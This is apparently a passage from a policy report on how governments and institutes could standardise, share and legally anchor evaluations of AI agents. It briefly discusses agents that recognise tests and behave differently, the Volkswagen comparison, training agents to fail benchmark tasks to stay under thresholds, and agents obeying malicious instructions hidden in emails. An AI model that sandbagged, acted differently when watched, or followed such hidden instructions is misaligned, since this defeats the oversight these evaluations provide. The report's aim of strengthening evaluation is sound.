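| What happens to a gap | The tool displays it | The reader can spot it from the checklist | A grader can mark the report down |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest of these reporting standards. It asks developers to state which results would show that a model has a dangerous capability and which would rule it out. It also asks for the number of runs, the uncertainty, and whether anyone checked automatic grading against human grading. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer gives it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. Outsiders can grade a report against STREAM's criteria, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers'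 reports with those criteria.

The argument for a strict template is that people write these reports in a hurry, just before a commercial release. A precise list saves them from deciding what matters and makes it harder to leave out an awkward result unnoticed. Staufer and colleagues also call for more specific templates, though they concede that the extra work could burden small organisations.

Reuel and colleagues take the opposite view. They call Evaluation Cards "permissive" because a card is useful even if half its fields are empty, and nobody is graded. They argue that forms filled in by hand duplicate work and have not been widely adopted. A strict form can also require information that makes no sense for a particular test, such as a temperature that nobody can set.

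The Network has not settled the question. The permissive side is probably right about long forms, but an institute in Kenya can't repeat an agent test from a card that marks the limits as missing.

A short core of required fields would meet most of both sides' concerns, if evaluators could leave a field blank as long as they explained why. STREAM already lets a developer without a human score explain its absence and offer another comparison. For agents, the core could contain the versions of the model and scaffold, the tools, the limits, the scoring method and the result of every run. Institutes could add anything else their subject needs, such as a threat model for a hacking test.

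The core need not heavily burden small institutes either, because software such as Inspect can record much of it during the run. The members would still have to make sure that one institute's software can read another's files. Kirgis and colleagues think it is too early to settle on one tool, but they want the different log formats to be compatible.

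## From shared guidance to standards and law

If the Network agreed on a reporting template, nobody would have to use it. Suppose the template included a rule that evaluators run every task five times. A standards committee could copy that rule into a formal standard, which would still be voluntary. A ministry could then refuse to buy any agent without a test report that follows the standard, or a legislature could require such a report before anyone sells an agent for certain jobs. If a second country accepted the report instead of requiring its own test, a company selling in both countries would save money by following the rule.

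Governments don't always take these steps in order, and some skip the standard altogether.

### The committees that write standards

The main international committee on AI standards is SC 42. It belongs to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint technical committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its members are national standards bodies, each with one vote. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Developing a standard often takes about three years, longer than the 20 months it took for the hacking benchmark Cybench to go from very hard to fully solved.

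SC 42's work on testing forms a series numbered 42119. The second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), applies an older software testing series to AI systems. The third part covers ways of checking a system, including simulation and formal methods. MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, reports that both parts cite its benchmarks as examples. Being cited as an example doesn't oblige anyone to use the benchmarks.

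The most relevant part for the Network is 42119-8, which Singapore proposed in April 2026. It would set out how organisations should benchmark generative AI systems and attack them to find weaknesses. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presents it as the first international standard of its kind. MLCommons, which is helping to write it, says the central question is what makes a benchmark useful. A good answer would settle much of what the selection procedure described earlier is meant to decide.

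None of these documents is specifically about agents. One obstacle is that committees need definitions before they can write requirements. In 2025 there was still no clear international consensus on the difference between an AI agent and "agentic AI", according to *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, run by the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. The committee adopts suitable standards from SC 42 and writes others to support the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. European standards can gain legal force that an ISO standard alone cannot. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks a finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard gets a "presumption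 of conformity", meaning regulators assume it meets the matching legal requirements unless they have evidence otherwise.

The standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional package of measures that the two organisations adopted in October 2025 to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Their objection is serious, because a standard has authority largely because the people who must follow it had a chance to argue about it.

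At least one standard, EN 18286, is finished. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) lists it as adopted in July and in force since 14 October. The standard covers how a company manages quality, so it doesn't help evaluators decide how many times to run a booking agent in a test.

### The EU regulates the model first

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025, already covers evaluations of the most powerful models in detail. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show how it does so.

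The Code asks for three qualities in a model evaluation:

- Internal validity means that the result is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. The airline benchmark that gave an idle agent 38% would fail on this point.

- External validity means that the result is a good guide to what the model does outside the test. An imitation airline site with three flights and no pop-ups may be too simple for that.

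- Reproducibility means that someone with the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results.

Signatories must also try as hard to elicit a model's abilities as a realistic misuser would, and must usually bring in independent outside evaluators. These rules fit closely with the Network's guidance. But the full results go to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. An evaluation can therefore satisfy the Code even if an institute in Kenya, for example, cannot reproduce it.

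The Act's duties for these providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Delays in the standards had already prompted calls to postpone the requirements, according to CMS.

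The company that trained a model must evaluate it now, but a company that puts the same model in a scaffold and lets it reject job applicants has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements. This is odd, because the second company's choice of tools and permissions may matter more to the applicants than anything in the model. An agent that only books flights would probably not count as high-risk.

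### The American framework that nobody has published

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), instructing several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other "trusted partners". The order expressly rules out using this framework as a mandatory licence.

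Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, nevertheless calls the arrangement a licensing system. He argues this at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), based on what happened after the order. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, making them unavailable to the public until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government cleared a wider launch on 8 July. Conner concludes that no single step amounts to a licence, but that a company that has seen this happen to a competitor will not treat a request as optional.

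Conner works at a progressive think tank that often criticises the administration, but *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, reaches a similar verdict. It describes the action against Anthropic as the mandatory preclearance that the order had disclaimed. The main objection to both is that one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch are not much evidence of a system. Conner also accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. "Licensing" probably describes fairly how the summer felt to developers, but it is harder to say whether it describes a settled policy, because the rules are secret.

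The Trump administration finished its AI testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them.

The test's secrecy matters more to the Network than whether it is called a "licence", because the test can delay a product and other members can't repeat it or find out what counts as passing. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British institute, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that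 only the US government would review the most advanced models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that unpredictable American policy is itself a barrier to cooperation.

Evaluators have good reasons to hide the tasks of a hacking test, but those reasons don't justify hiding the procedure. NIST publishes the procedure for its own sequestered tests.

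### CAISI becomes CAISSI

In the autumn of 2026, after Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence", the American member of the Network changed its name again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, describes NASA's rush to comply with the order. Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, sees the new label as part of an effort to change the public narrative about AI. In recent American documents, "SI" usually means ordinary AI, so foreign readers may think a test report concerns something far more powerful than it does.

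NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's duties. Apart from the new term, they are close to those the Commerce Department gave it in June 2025. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and works with NIST to ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

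The centre has said that it will advocate in the Network for US interests as well as for good measurement, and NIST notes that the eight points of agreement reflect many of the centre's own efforts. Other members also pursue national interests, though usually in softer language. But a member whose job includes resisting foreign regulation is unlikely to help write a test method intended for European law, though it may still help write a good method that European law later adopts.

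Some of the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which describes concerns about the centre's independence. That independence affects whether other countries can rely on the centre's results. A Canadian reading an American test report on an American company's agent needs to believe that nobody in politics had a reason to change the score.

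In November the centre published a draft on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much an AI system improves what people can do. In the DualChem tests, the uplift for chemistry graduates was about 16 percentage points. The same model might produce a very different figure with school leavers or professors, so two countries can compare uplift only if they recruit similar people. When they test agents, they also have to agree on how much of the job a participant may hand over to the agent.

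NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, is the main American programme on agents. It has three parts:

- voluntary guidelines that feed into standards led by industry
- open protocols, so that agents from different companies can work together
- research on security and on how an agent proves its identity and authority

It focuses more on making agents secure and compatible than on creating a common way to score them. The resulting standards could still become hard to avoid. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, advises financial institutions to take part early, before the standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions.

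Procurement may be the quickest way to make shared guidance binding in the United States, because it needs no new law. In March the centre agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, evaluate AI systems on a shared platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) mentions guidelines for tests before a purchase and tools for measuring performance afterwards. If federal buyers asked for test reports in a set format, sellers would produce them, and a foreign ministry could ask for the same report at almost no extra cost.

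### Singapore, Japan and South Korea

Singapore relies mostly on tools and standards that companies choose to use. It built the testing software Moonshot, led the largest part of the Network's agent exercise, and has now taken its ideas on testing to SC 42. This approach suits a small country because few developers would redesign an agent to suit Singaporean law, but many would follow an ISO standard that their customers everywhere had started to ask for.

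Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is also light and contains no fines. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes further and includes fines, although the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. The Network's three East and Southeast Asian members therefore differ on whether developers must test, but they have worked together on testing methods. This is fairly good evidence that countries can share a method without matching laws.

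### What the United States and China have announced

China takes part in SC 42. Experts from China, the United States and Britain were among the 250 or so people at the committee's April meeting in Singapore, which more than 35 national bodies attended, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). A formal standard is therefore one way to agree on a common test method with China, which remains outside the Network.

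The United States and China have also discussed AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios wrote in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

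US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

None of these announcements included a method for testing agents. The incident channel could still help with testing, because the two countries would have to decide what counts as an incident. For example, the American definition leaves out actions caused by an attacker, and a Chinese one might include them.

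### Accepting another country's results

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. Other fields have developed it over decades, mostly with two tools.

The first is accreditation, in which an independent body inspects a laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and impartiality against the standard ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation bodies also inspect one another, and since 2001 an international arrangement has allowed reports from accredited laboratories in one country to be accepted in many others.

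The other is comparison between laboratories. An organiser sends the same sample to each of them, such as water with a known amount of lead, and checks whether their answers agree. A common measure for two laboratories is

E = (x₁ − x₂) ÷ √(U₁² + U₂²)

where x is each laboratory's result and U is half the width of its 95% interval. If E is between −1 and 1, the results count as consistent.

The Korean and Singaporean office tests, described earlier, show how this could work for agents. Model B completed the whole job in 66% of about 120 runs in Singapore and 51% of about 120 in Korea. The margins of error are about 8.5 and 9 points, so E is 15 ÷ √(8.5² + 9²), or about 1.2, and the institutes fail. For Models A and C, the absolute value of E is about 0.2 and 0.8, respectively, so the institutes pass.

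Results can pass this measure just because the institutes ran too few tests, since fewer runs widen the margins of error. With only 30 runs each, the institutes' margins for Model B would double, E would fall to about 0.6, and the same 15-point gap would pass. A protocol for comparing agent tests therefore has to set a maximum margin of error.

Agent testing lacks most of what makes recognition possible in other fields. It has no formal standard method against which an accreditor could inspect a laboratory. A developer can also update or withdraw a model a week after the test report comes out, whereas a water sample stays much the same. And an institute may not get access to the model at all.

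The lack of a stable sample is the easiest problem to solve. An openly available model is a fixed file that every institute can download. With a frozen scaffold and a copy of the imitation websites, it could serve as the reference agent. Institutes would test it once or twice a year and publish their values of E. This agent will be weaker than the newest closed ones, so agreement on its results doesn't guarantee agreement on theirs. But institutes that disagree on the reference agent should not recognise each other's results on anything else.

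Even friendly governments will limit what they share. Thurnherr (2025) argues that the British and American institutes, which have the leading AI companies in their jurisdictions, should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. Withholding the details of a dangerous test is sensible, but members would then sometimes have to rely on a score they can't inspect. Accreditation would help most in those cases.

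The chemical industry offers a more modest model. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, have accepted one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice. They can still reach different decisions from the same data, so one country can ban a pesticide that another allows. For agents, Canada could accept Singapore's finding that an agent obeyed 3% of hidden instructions and still decide that 3% is too high for its tax office. Governments could accept each other's results in this way without agreeing on common pass marks, which they are far from doing.

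### Why a benchmark score in law ages badly

If a legislature had passed a law in August 2024 requiring extra safeguards for any agent that solved more than half of Cybench, the limit would have looked strict but sensible, because no model came close to it at the time. Less than two years later, the benchmark was saturated. Most new agents would now fall under the law, including some that are not especially dangerous by current standards, and the score would not distinguish them from those that are. The tasks have also been public for more than two years, and a developer could have trained its agent to fail them to stay under the limit.

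Putting a number in a law has advantages because companies can tell whether they comply, courts can apply it, and elected politicians have to defend it. But a legislature can take years to correct it.

The alternative is to put the procedure in law and leave the tasks replaceable. The law would name the ability that matters, such as breaking into a company's network without help. It would require a test under recorded conditions and have a public authority choose the tasks and set the limit. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly recommends that Britain delegate thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats to well-resourced authorities instead of fixing them in primary legislation.

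The authority then has to keep the limit equally strict when it changes the tasks, which it can do by running the reference agent on both the old and new sets. Suppose the limit is 50% on the old tasks, and the reference agent scores 40% on those but 30% on the new ones. The new tasks are harder, so a 50% limit would be too lenient.

One way to adjust the limit is to use odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The agent's odds fell from 40:60, or 0.67, to 30:70, or 0.43, so the new odds are 0.64 times the old ones. A 50% limit has odds of 1, so the new limit has odds of 0.64, or a score of 39%. This assumes that the new tasks are harder by the same factor for every agent. The authority should test that assumption with several agents, since it would not hold for one that is unusually good at the new kind of task.

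Fixing the procedure too rigidly can make tests easy to recognise. For years, European regulators tested cars' emissions on a fixed laboratory cycle that manufacturers knew in advance. Volkswagen's software recognised such tests and turned the emission controls up during them and down on the road. Europe has since added tests on real roads. An AI agent might recognise a test without being programmed to, so the procedure should let the authority vary the details without notice.

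Delegation also gives officials a lot of power. Trump's order, for example, fixes a process but leaves the tasks and the threshold to the NSA. Conner's proposed remedies include disclosure, judicial review and a clear procedure for restricting a model. An authority that sets limits for agents could publish its method and reasons, give notice before changing a limit, and let companies challenge results without revealing next year's tasks.

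## Where developers and regulators disagree

Developers and regulators mostly agree on how to test AI, at least when they answer as individuals. In 2026, a project called Evals Consensus asked 121 people in four groups about 32 evaluation practices over two rounds, and they agreed on 27.

The project used the Delphi method, in which participants rate proposals separately, see how the others answered, and then rate the proposals again. This makes it harder for one loud or senior person to sway the rest. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the study as preregistered, meaning the organisers fixed their method in advance. The Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* names David Manheim as the project's head of methodology.

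A count like 27 depends on how much agreement the organisers require, and on whether they require it from participants overall or from each group. If 20 of the 121 people worked in industry and all of them rejected a practice that everyone else accepted, overall support would still be 83%. A government that looked only at the overall figure would miss the companies' opposition.

The participants did not speak for their employers, so an engineer's endorsement of a practice does not commit the company to it. People could also volunteer through the project's website, and those who did probably favor common rules more than those who didn't. The 27 agreements may therefore overstate what companies and governments would sign.

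In one dispute, regulators wanted to require pre-run checks that outsiders can verify, and industry opposed the requirement. For a booking agent, such a check could show that the sandbox has no connection to a real airline and that the scoring program rejects a ticket for the wrong day. The best argument for the requirement is that testers who dislike a score can always find a fault in the test afterwards. The strongest objection is that each check can delay a launch and may require showing confidential systems to outsiders.

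Preregistration could settle part of this. *PREP-Eval v1.0* is a step-by-step guide to planning and reporting an evaluation, and it has the evaluator register the plan first. A company that wants to keep its plan confidential could publish a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the plan, so that outsiders could later confirm the plan hadn't changed. But a registered plan doesn't prove that the test setup works. UK AISI could have registered an excellent plan for its July hacking test and still have connected the agents to the internet. A joint position could call for a registered plan in every case, and for an outside check of the sandbox only where a failure could hurt someone.

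### Neither side is a bloc

Some developers now want stricter rules than the American government does. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a limit on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

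*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how other companies asked for different things that week. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said there was no way forward without regulation. Only Amodei's proposal comes close to specifying who would test what.

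David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. He had already said in September that making AI safe was up to its developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). The European Commission, by contrast, can already demand documents and fine companies. A developer that asks for mandatory tests therefore has the Commission's support but faces opposition from the White House.

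The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, takes a more cautious position than some of its members' leaders. In its report on third-party assessment, the Forum describes outside tests as something developers arrange "where appropriate" and acknowledges that member companies often differ in what they want from such tests and how they run them. Governments that negotiate with "industry" should find out whether they are hearing the Forum's shared position or one chief executive's view.

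### How much an evaluator may see

The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect a company's training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This caution is reasonable because a thief who copies the weights can keep the model permanently and remove its safeguards, and each evaluator with a login is another person the thief could bribe or trick.

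But evaluators with too little access can miss important problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditors who can examine non-public information, reports that most evaluators can only send a model requests and read its replies. With that access, an evaluator can count how often a booking agent buys the wrong ticket, but can't find out whether the company's staff have recorded double payments or whether the test questions were in the training data.

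The Forum's minimum level of access depends on the purpose of the assessment. An assessor who checks a developer's result may need the model and the original test documents. One who brings new methods needs more hands-on time and perhaps a version of the model with limited safety training. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei would go further and require "roughly employee-like access" to companies' safety practices and risk controls.

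Even access to a company's operations may not produce useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful now that key companies have promised such access. An evaluator could spend a year inside a company with a staff badge and then report that people there take safety seriously, but an institute in Canada could not use that finding.

The two sides could settle this by starting from what the developer claims and working out what an evaluator needs to check it:

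| The developer's claim | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| The agent books 90% of trips correctly | The agent that customers get, and every transcript |
| The model isn't able to break into a company's network | A version without safeguards, and a large token budget |
| Nobody trained the model on this benchmark | A search of the training data, which the company can run while the evaluator watches |
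| The agent has caused no serious incidents | Internal incident records, and staff who are free to talk |

None of these requires anyone outside the company to hold the weights. A company could refuse access, but it would have to drop the claim. If a law required the claim before release, a company that refused access could not launch the agent, so developers and regulators would instead dispute which claims the law should require.

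### Who picks the evaluator

AI companies usually choose their outside evaluators, but government institutes also test some models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select.

Developers have a practical case for choosing their own evaluators. Few organisations can evaluate agents securely, and few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. The developer often knows best who is qualified. A regulator that assigned evaluators in rotation might send a company someone with no experience of running AI agents.

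The Frontier Model Forum also uses a loose idea of independence, allowing a company's own staff to do some open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently separate from the teams that normally do the testing. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, rules out any evaluator that an AI company owns or governs. If a joint document asked for "independent" testing without defining the word, both forums could support it and mean different things.

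The AI Evaluator Forum had already published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. *Governance*, by Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum, dates the standard to 4 December 2025 and describes it as including a checklist. Dave and colleagues note that METR and RAND are also founding members, and that the European AI Office endorsed the standard's key provisions. At least one regulator and several evaluators are close to a common position on these conditions.

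In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister and sets up an organisation that evaluates it. While he is testing the company's model, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

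A longer disclosure form would fix most of this, but it wouldn't address another of Bak-Coleman's objections, that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. This applies even to an evaluator with no shares, relatives or former colleagues in the industry, as long as the company chooses the next evaluator.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. If developers paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the evaluators, evaluators would not lose their next contract for writing a harsh report. The clearinghouse would need close oversight too. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poorly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. If the clearinghouse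 accredited only experts on weapons and hacking, for example, there might be nobody to check whether a customer-service agent refuses refunds unfairly.

One compromise for the first few years would be to have two evaluators assess each agent, one chosen by the developer for expertise and one chosen by a public body. The AI Evaluator Forum already wants companies to embed several evaluators and let them report where they disagree. Readers could compare the two reports on each agent to see whether the evaluator chosen by the developer was consistently more lenient.

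### Who sees the private tests

Regulators and evaluators want to keep some test tasks secret from developers, who could otherwise train on them. Developers reply that a secret test may be flawed. Their concern is reasonable, because people found many faults in public benchmarks once they could read the tasks.

Developers, too, have private tests that nobody else can run. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that companies hand these to outside organisations, which would run them on many companies' models and share only the results. Its examples include Anthropic's tests of misbehaviour by agents and the private part of OpenAI's GDPval. It also suggests that, until such organisations exist, companies agree on how to run open benchmarks and sign a joint report of the results.

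A right of appeal could make secret tests more acceptable. After scoring, a developer could see the transcripts of, say, 20 failed tasks from a 300-task test and argue that the test was at fault. The evaluator would retire those 20 tasks whatever the outcome. If the developer won half of its appeals and the evaluator counted those tasks as passes, the score would rise by 3.3 percentage points, which is enough to correct an unfair result without making a bad agent look good. An independent reviewer should decide the appeals, since neither the developer nor the test's designer is neutral.

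### How long a test can hold up a release

Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and has delayed training its next model from November to January. The US framework's 30-day limit, by contrast, concerns public release.

The Frontier Model Forum would let developers choose the timing and depth of evaluation most likely to produce a meaningful result. This makes technical sense because an early version of a model may behave differently from the one customers get. Developers also lose sales while they wait for evaluations to finish, and a company that waits alone may lose those sales to a competitor.

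Evaluators worry that a rushed test will give false reassurance. As a rough example, 300 tasks with five runs each make 1,500 runs. If each run takes two hours and the evaluator can do 50 at once, the runs take 60 hours. Reading a tenth of the transcripts at half an hour each takes another 75 hours, or about two weeks for one person. The evaluator then has to fix faulty tasks and rerun them. Fourteen days would be tight for a small institute, and 30 would probably be enough for a test of this size, but not for one that has to be built from scratch.

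The starting date matters as much as the number of days. A company could announce a 30-day test and spend the first three weeks arranging logins. A fair rule would start the test period when the evaluator has a working copy of the release version and its documentation, and end it on a fixed day even if the evaluator has not finished. The evaluator would then have to report any unfinished work.

Evaluation also matters before and after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment. Companies also use agents internally before selling them, which is why Amodei wants a risk assessment when training or internal use begins. A joint position could call for a short retest after any significant change to the model, tools or permissions, and reserve the long test for new models.

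### Who pays, and how many times

Sacks's argument against Amodei is mostly about cost. Big companies can absorb a fixed testing cost, especially if they sell a single family of models, but he says this is unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. A $500,000 test would be 0.005% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 25% for one that brings in $2 million.

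Amodei's proposals apply to frontier models, the most capable ones, so most small models would not need these tests. Sacks could reply that thresholds tend to change, and that a start-up that customises a frontier model may not know whether it needs a new test. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, particularly those that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

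Anthropic could well gain from rules its smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. But that doesn't make the rules bad, and they would also give the government power to block Anthropic's models. A more useful question is whether the cost of a test rises with what the agent can do and access. Sacks would be right if a booking agent with a $200 spending limit needed the same test as an agent that can break into hospitals.

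His argument is also a good reason for countries to share tests. If ten countries each required their own $500,000 test, a start-up would pay $5 million. If one country ran the full test and the other nine ran checks at a tenth of the price, the total would be $950,000.

Regulators can answer that repeating a test is sometimes useful. Korea and Singapore got success rates 15 percentage points apart for the same office agent, and neither would have noticed the difference if it had simply accepted the other's report. The Frontier Model Forum, which worries about the cost of replication, says assessors usually repeat only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. That would be a sensible rule for governments too.

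European officials have suggested a way to decide about the rest. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*, their paper in *Science* proposes first checking whether an evaluation is suitable and necessary for its purpose, then weighing its burden against its effectiveness. By that standard, Kenya would not need to repeat a Singaporean test of whether an agent can add up a bill, but it might well need its own test of whether the agent can handle M-Pesa in Kiswahili.

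### Publishing bad results

A company has legitimate reasons not to publish a bad result immediately. The report may describe a weakness that attackers could exploit before the company fixes it. The score may also be wrong, as when a bug in HCAST made one of Anthropic's models look worse than it was.

Outside evaluators want the final word on their own reports. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for full editorial control and openness about methods, findings and terms of access. The Frontier Model Forum's principles for effective assessments include comprehensive reporting of results but not editorial control. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that companies sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them or leave out the testing methods.

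Selective publication can mislead even if every report is accurate. If an agent obeys 10% of the malicious instructions hidden in emails, and five evaluators each test it on 50 such emails, their results will differ by chance, and the lowest will on average be about 5%. A company that published only that report would make its agent look twice as safe as it is.

Clinical researchers partly address this problem by registering each trial before it begins. AI evaluators could register their evaluations too, so that a missing report would at least be noticeable. They could then publish each report after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, with the developer's reply attached and any dangerous details removed. If the developer repaired a weakness before publication, the report should give the results from before and after the repair.

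Governments need to accept this rule too. A ministry may not want to publish a poor result for an agent it has just bought, and the American testing framework is entirely secret. Both the company and the regulator may oppose evaluators who want to publish.

Amodei's proposal has a further gap. He would make companies disclose serious incidents and share key sensitive information with independent evaluators "and/or" regulators. Because of the "or", a company could tell only an evaluator, under a confidentiality agreement, and not the government. A joint position should require a report to a public authority.

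### When a score should have consequences

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that evaluators' work is worth little until governments ban dangerous capabilities, and that this work may do harm by moving the burden of proof away from AI companies. Its writer knew of no outside evaluation that had ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model.

A comment on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* points out that regulation does exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators helped get such laws passed. The essay's claim about blocked models has also become harder to defend since June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, although outsiders can't tell what part a test score played in that decision.

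Companies already take on duties when a model reaches certain scores, but they set most of those duties themselves. Under the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a model that crosses a capability threshold needs extra protections, and the developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model at that point, under a defined procedure that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". There is little dispute that a score should have consequences, but there is disagreement about who sets the threshold and who can enforce it.

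Developers' best argument against an automatic penalty is that scores are imprecise. Suppose a law required costly safeguards for any agent that solves more than 20% of a 100-task hacking benchmark. An agent with a true success rate of 18% would have about a one in four chance of scoring above the limit, and one with a true rate of 22% would have more than a one in three chance of staying within it. Either error could be expensive, and the second could also be dangerous because the law would not require safeguards for an agent that should have them.

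Regulators can reply that they will never have a perfect measurement, and that a wide margin of error shouldn't exempt an agent from regulation. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. An interval of 14% to 30% is not enough to act against the company if the state has to show that an agent is dangerous, but it is enough to require safeguards if the company has to show that the agent is safe. Altman and Brockman's proposal puts the burden on the companies, at least for the most powerful systems.

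A two-stage rule would reduce both kinds of error. A first score near or above the limit would trigger temporary safeguards and a larger test by a different evaluator. Only the second result would trigger lasting duties, and the company could appeal. The company would also have a reason to cooperate, because the larger test would be its quickest way out of the temporary safeguards.

### Who answers for what deployers build

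A deployer is a company that puts someone else's model into its own product. The model's developer can't foresee every tool that a deployer will connect to it. If a travel agency gives its AI booking agent the company's bank login, the developer can reasonably say that it never tested the model with that kind of access.

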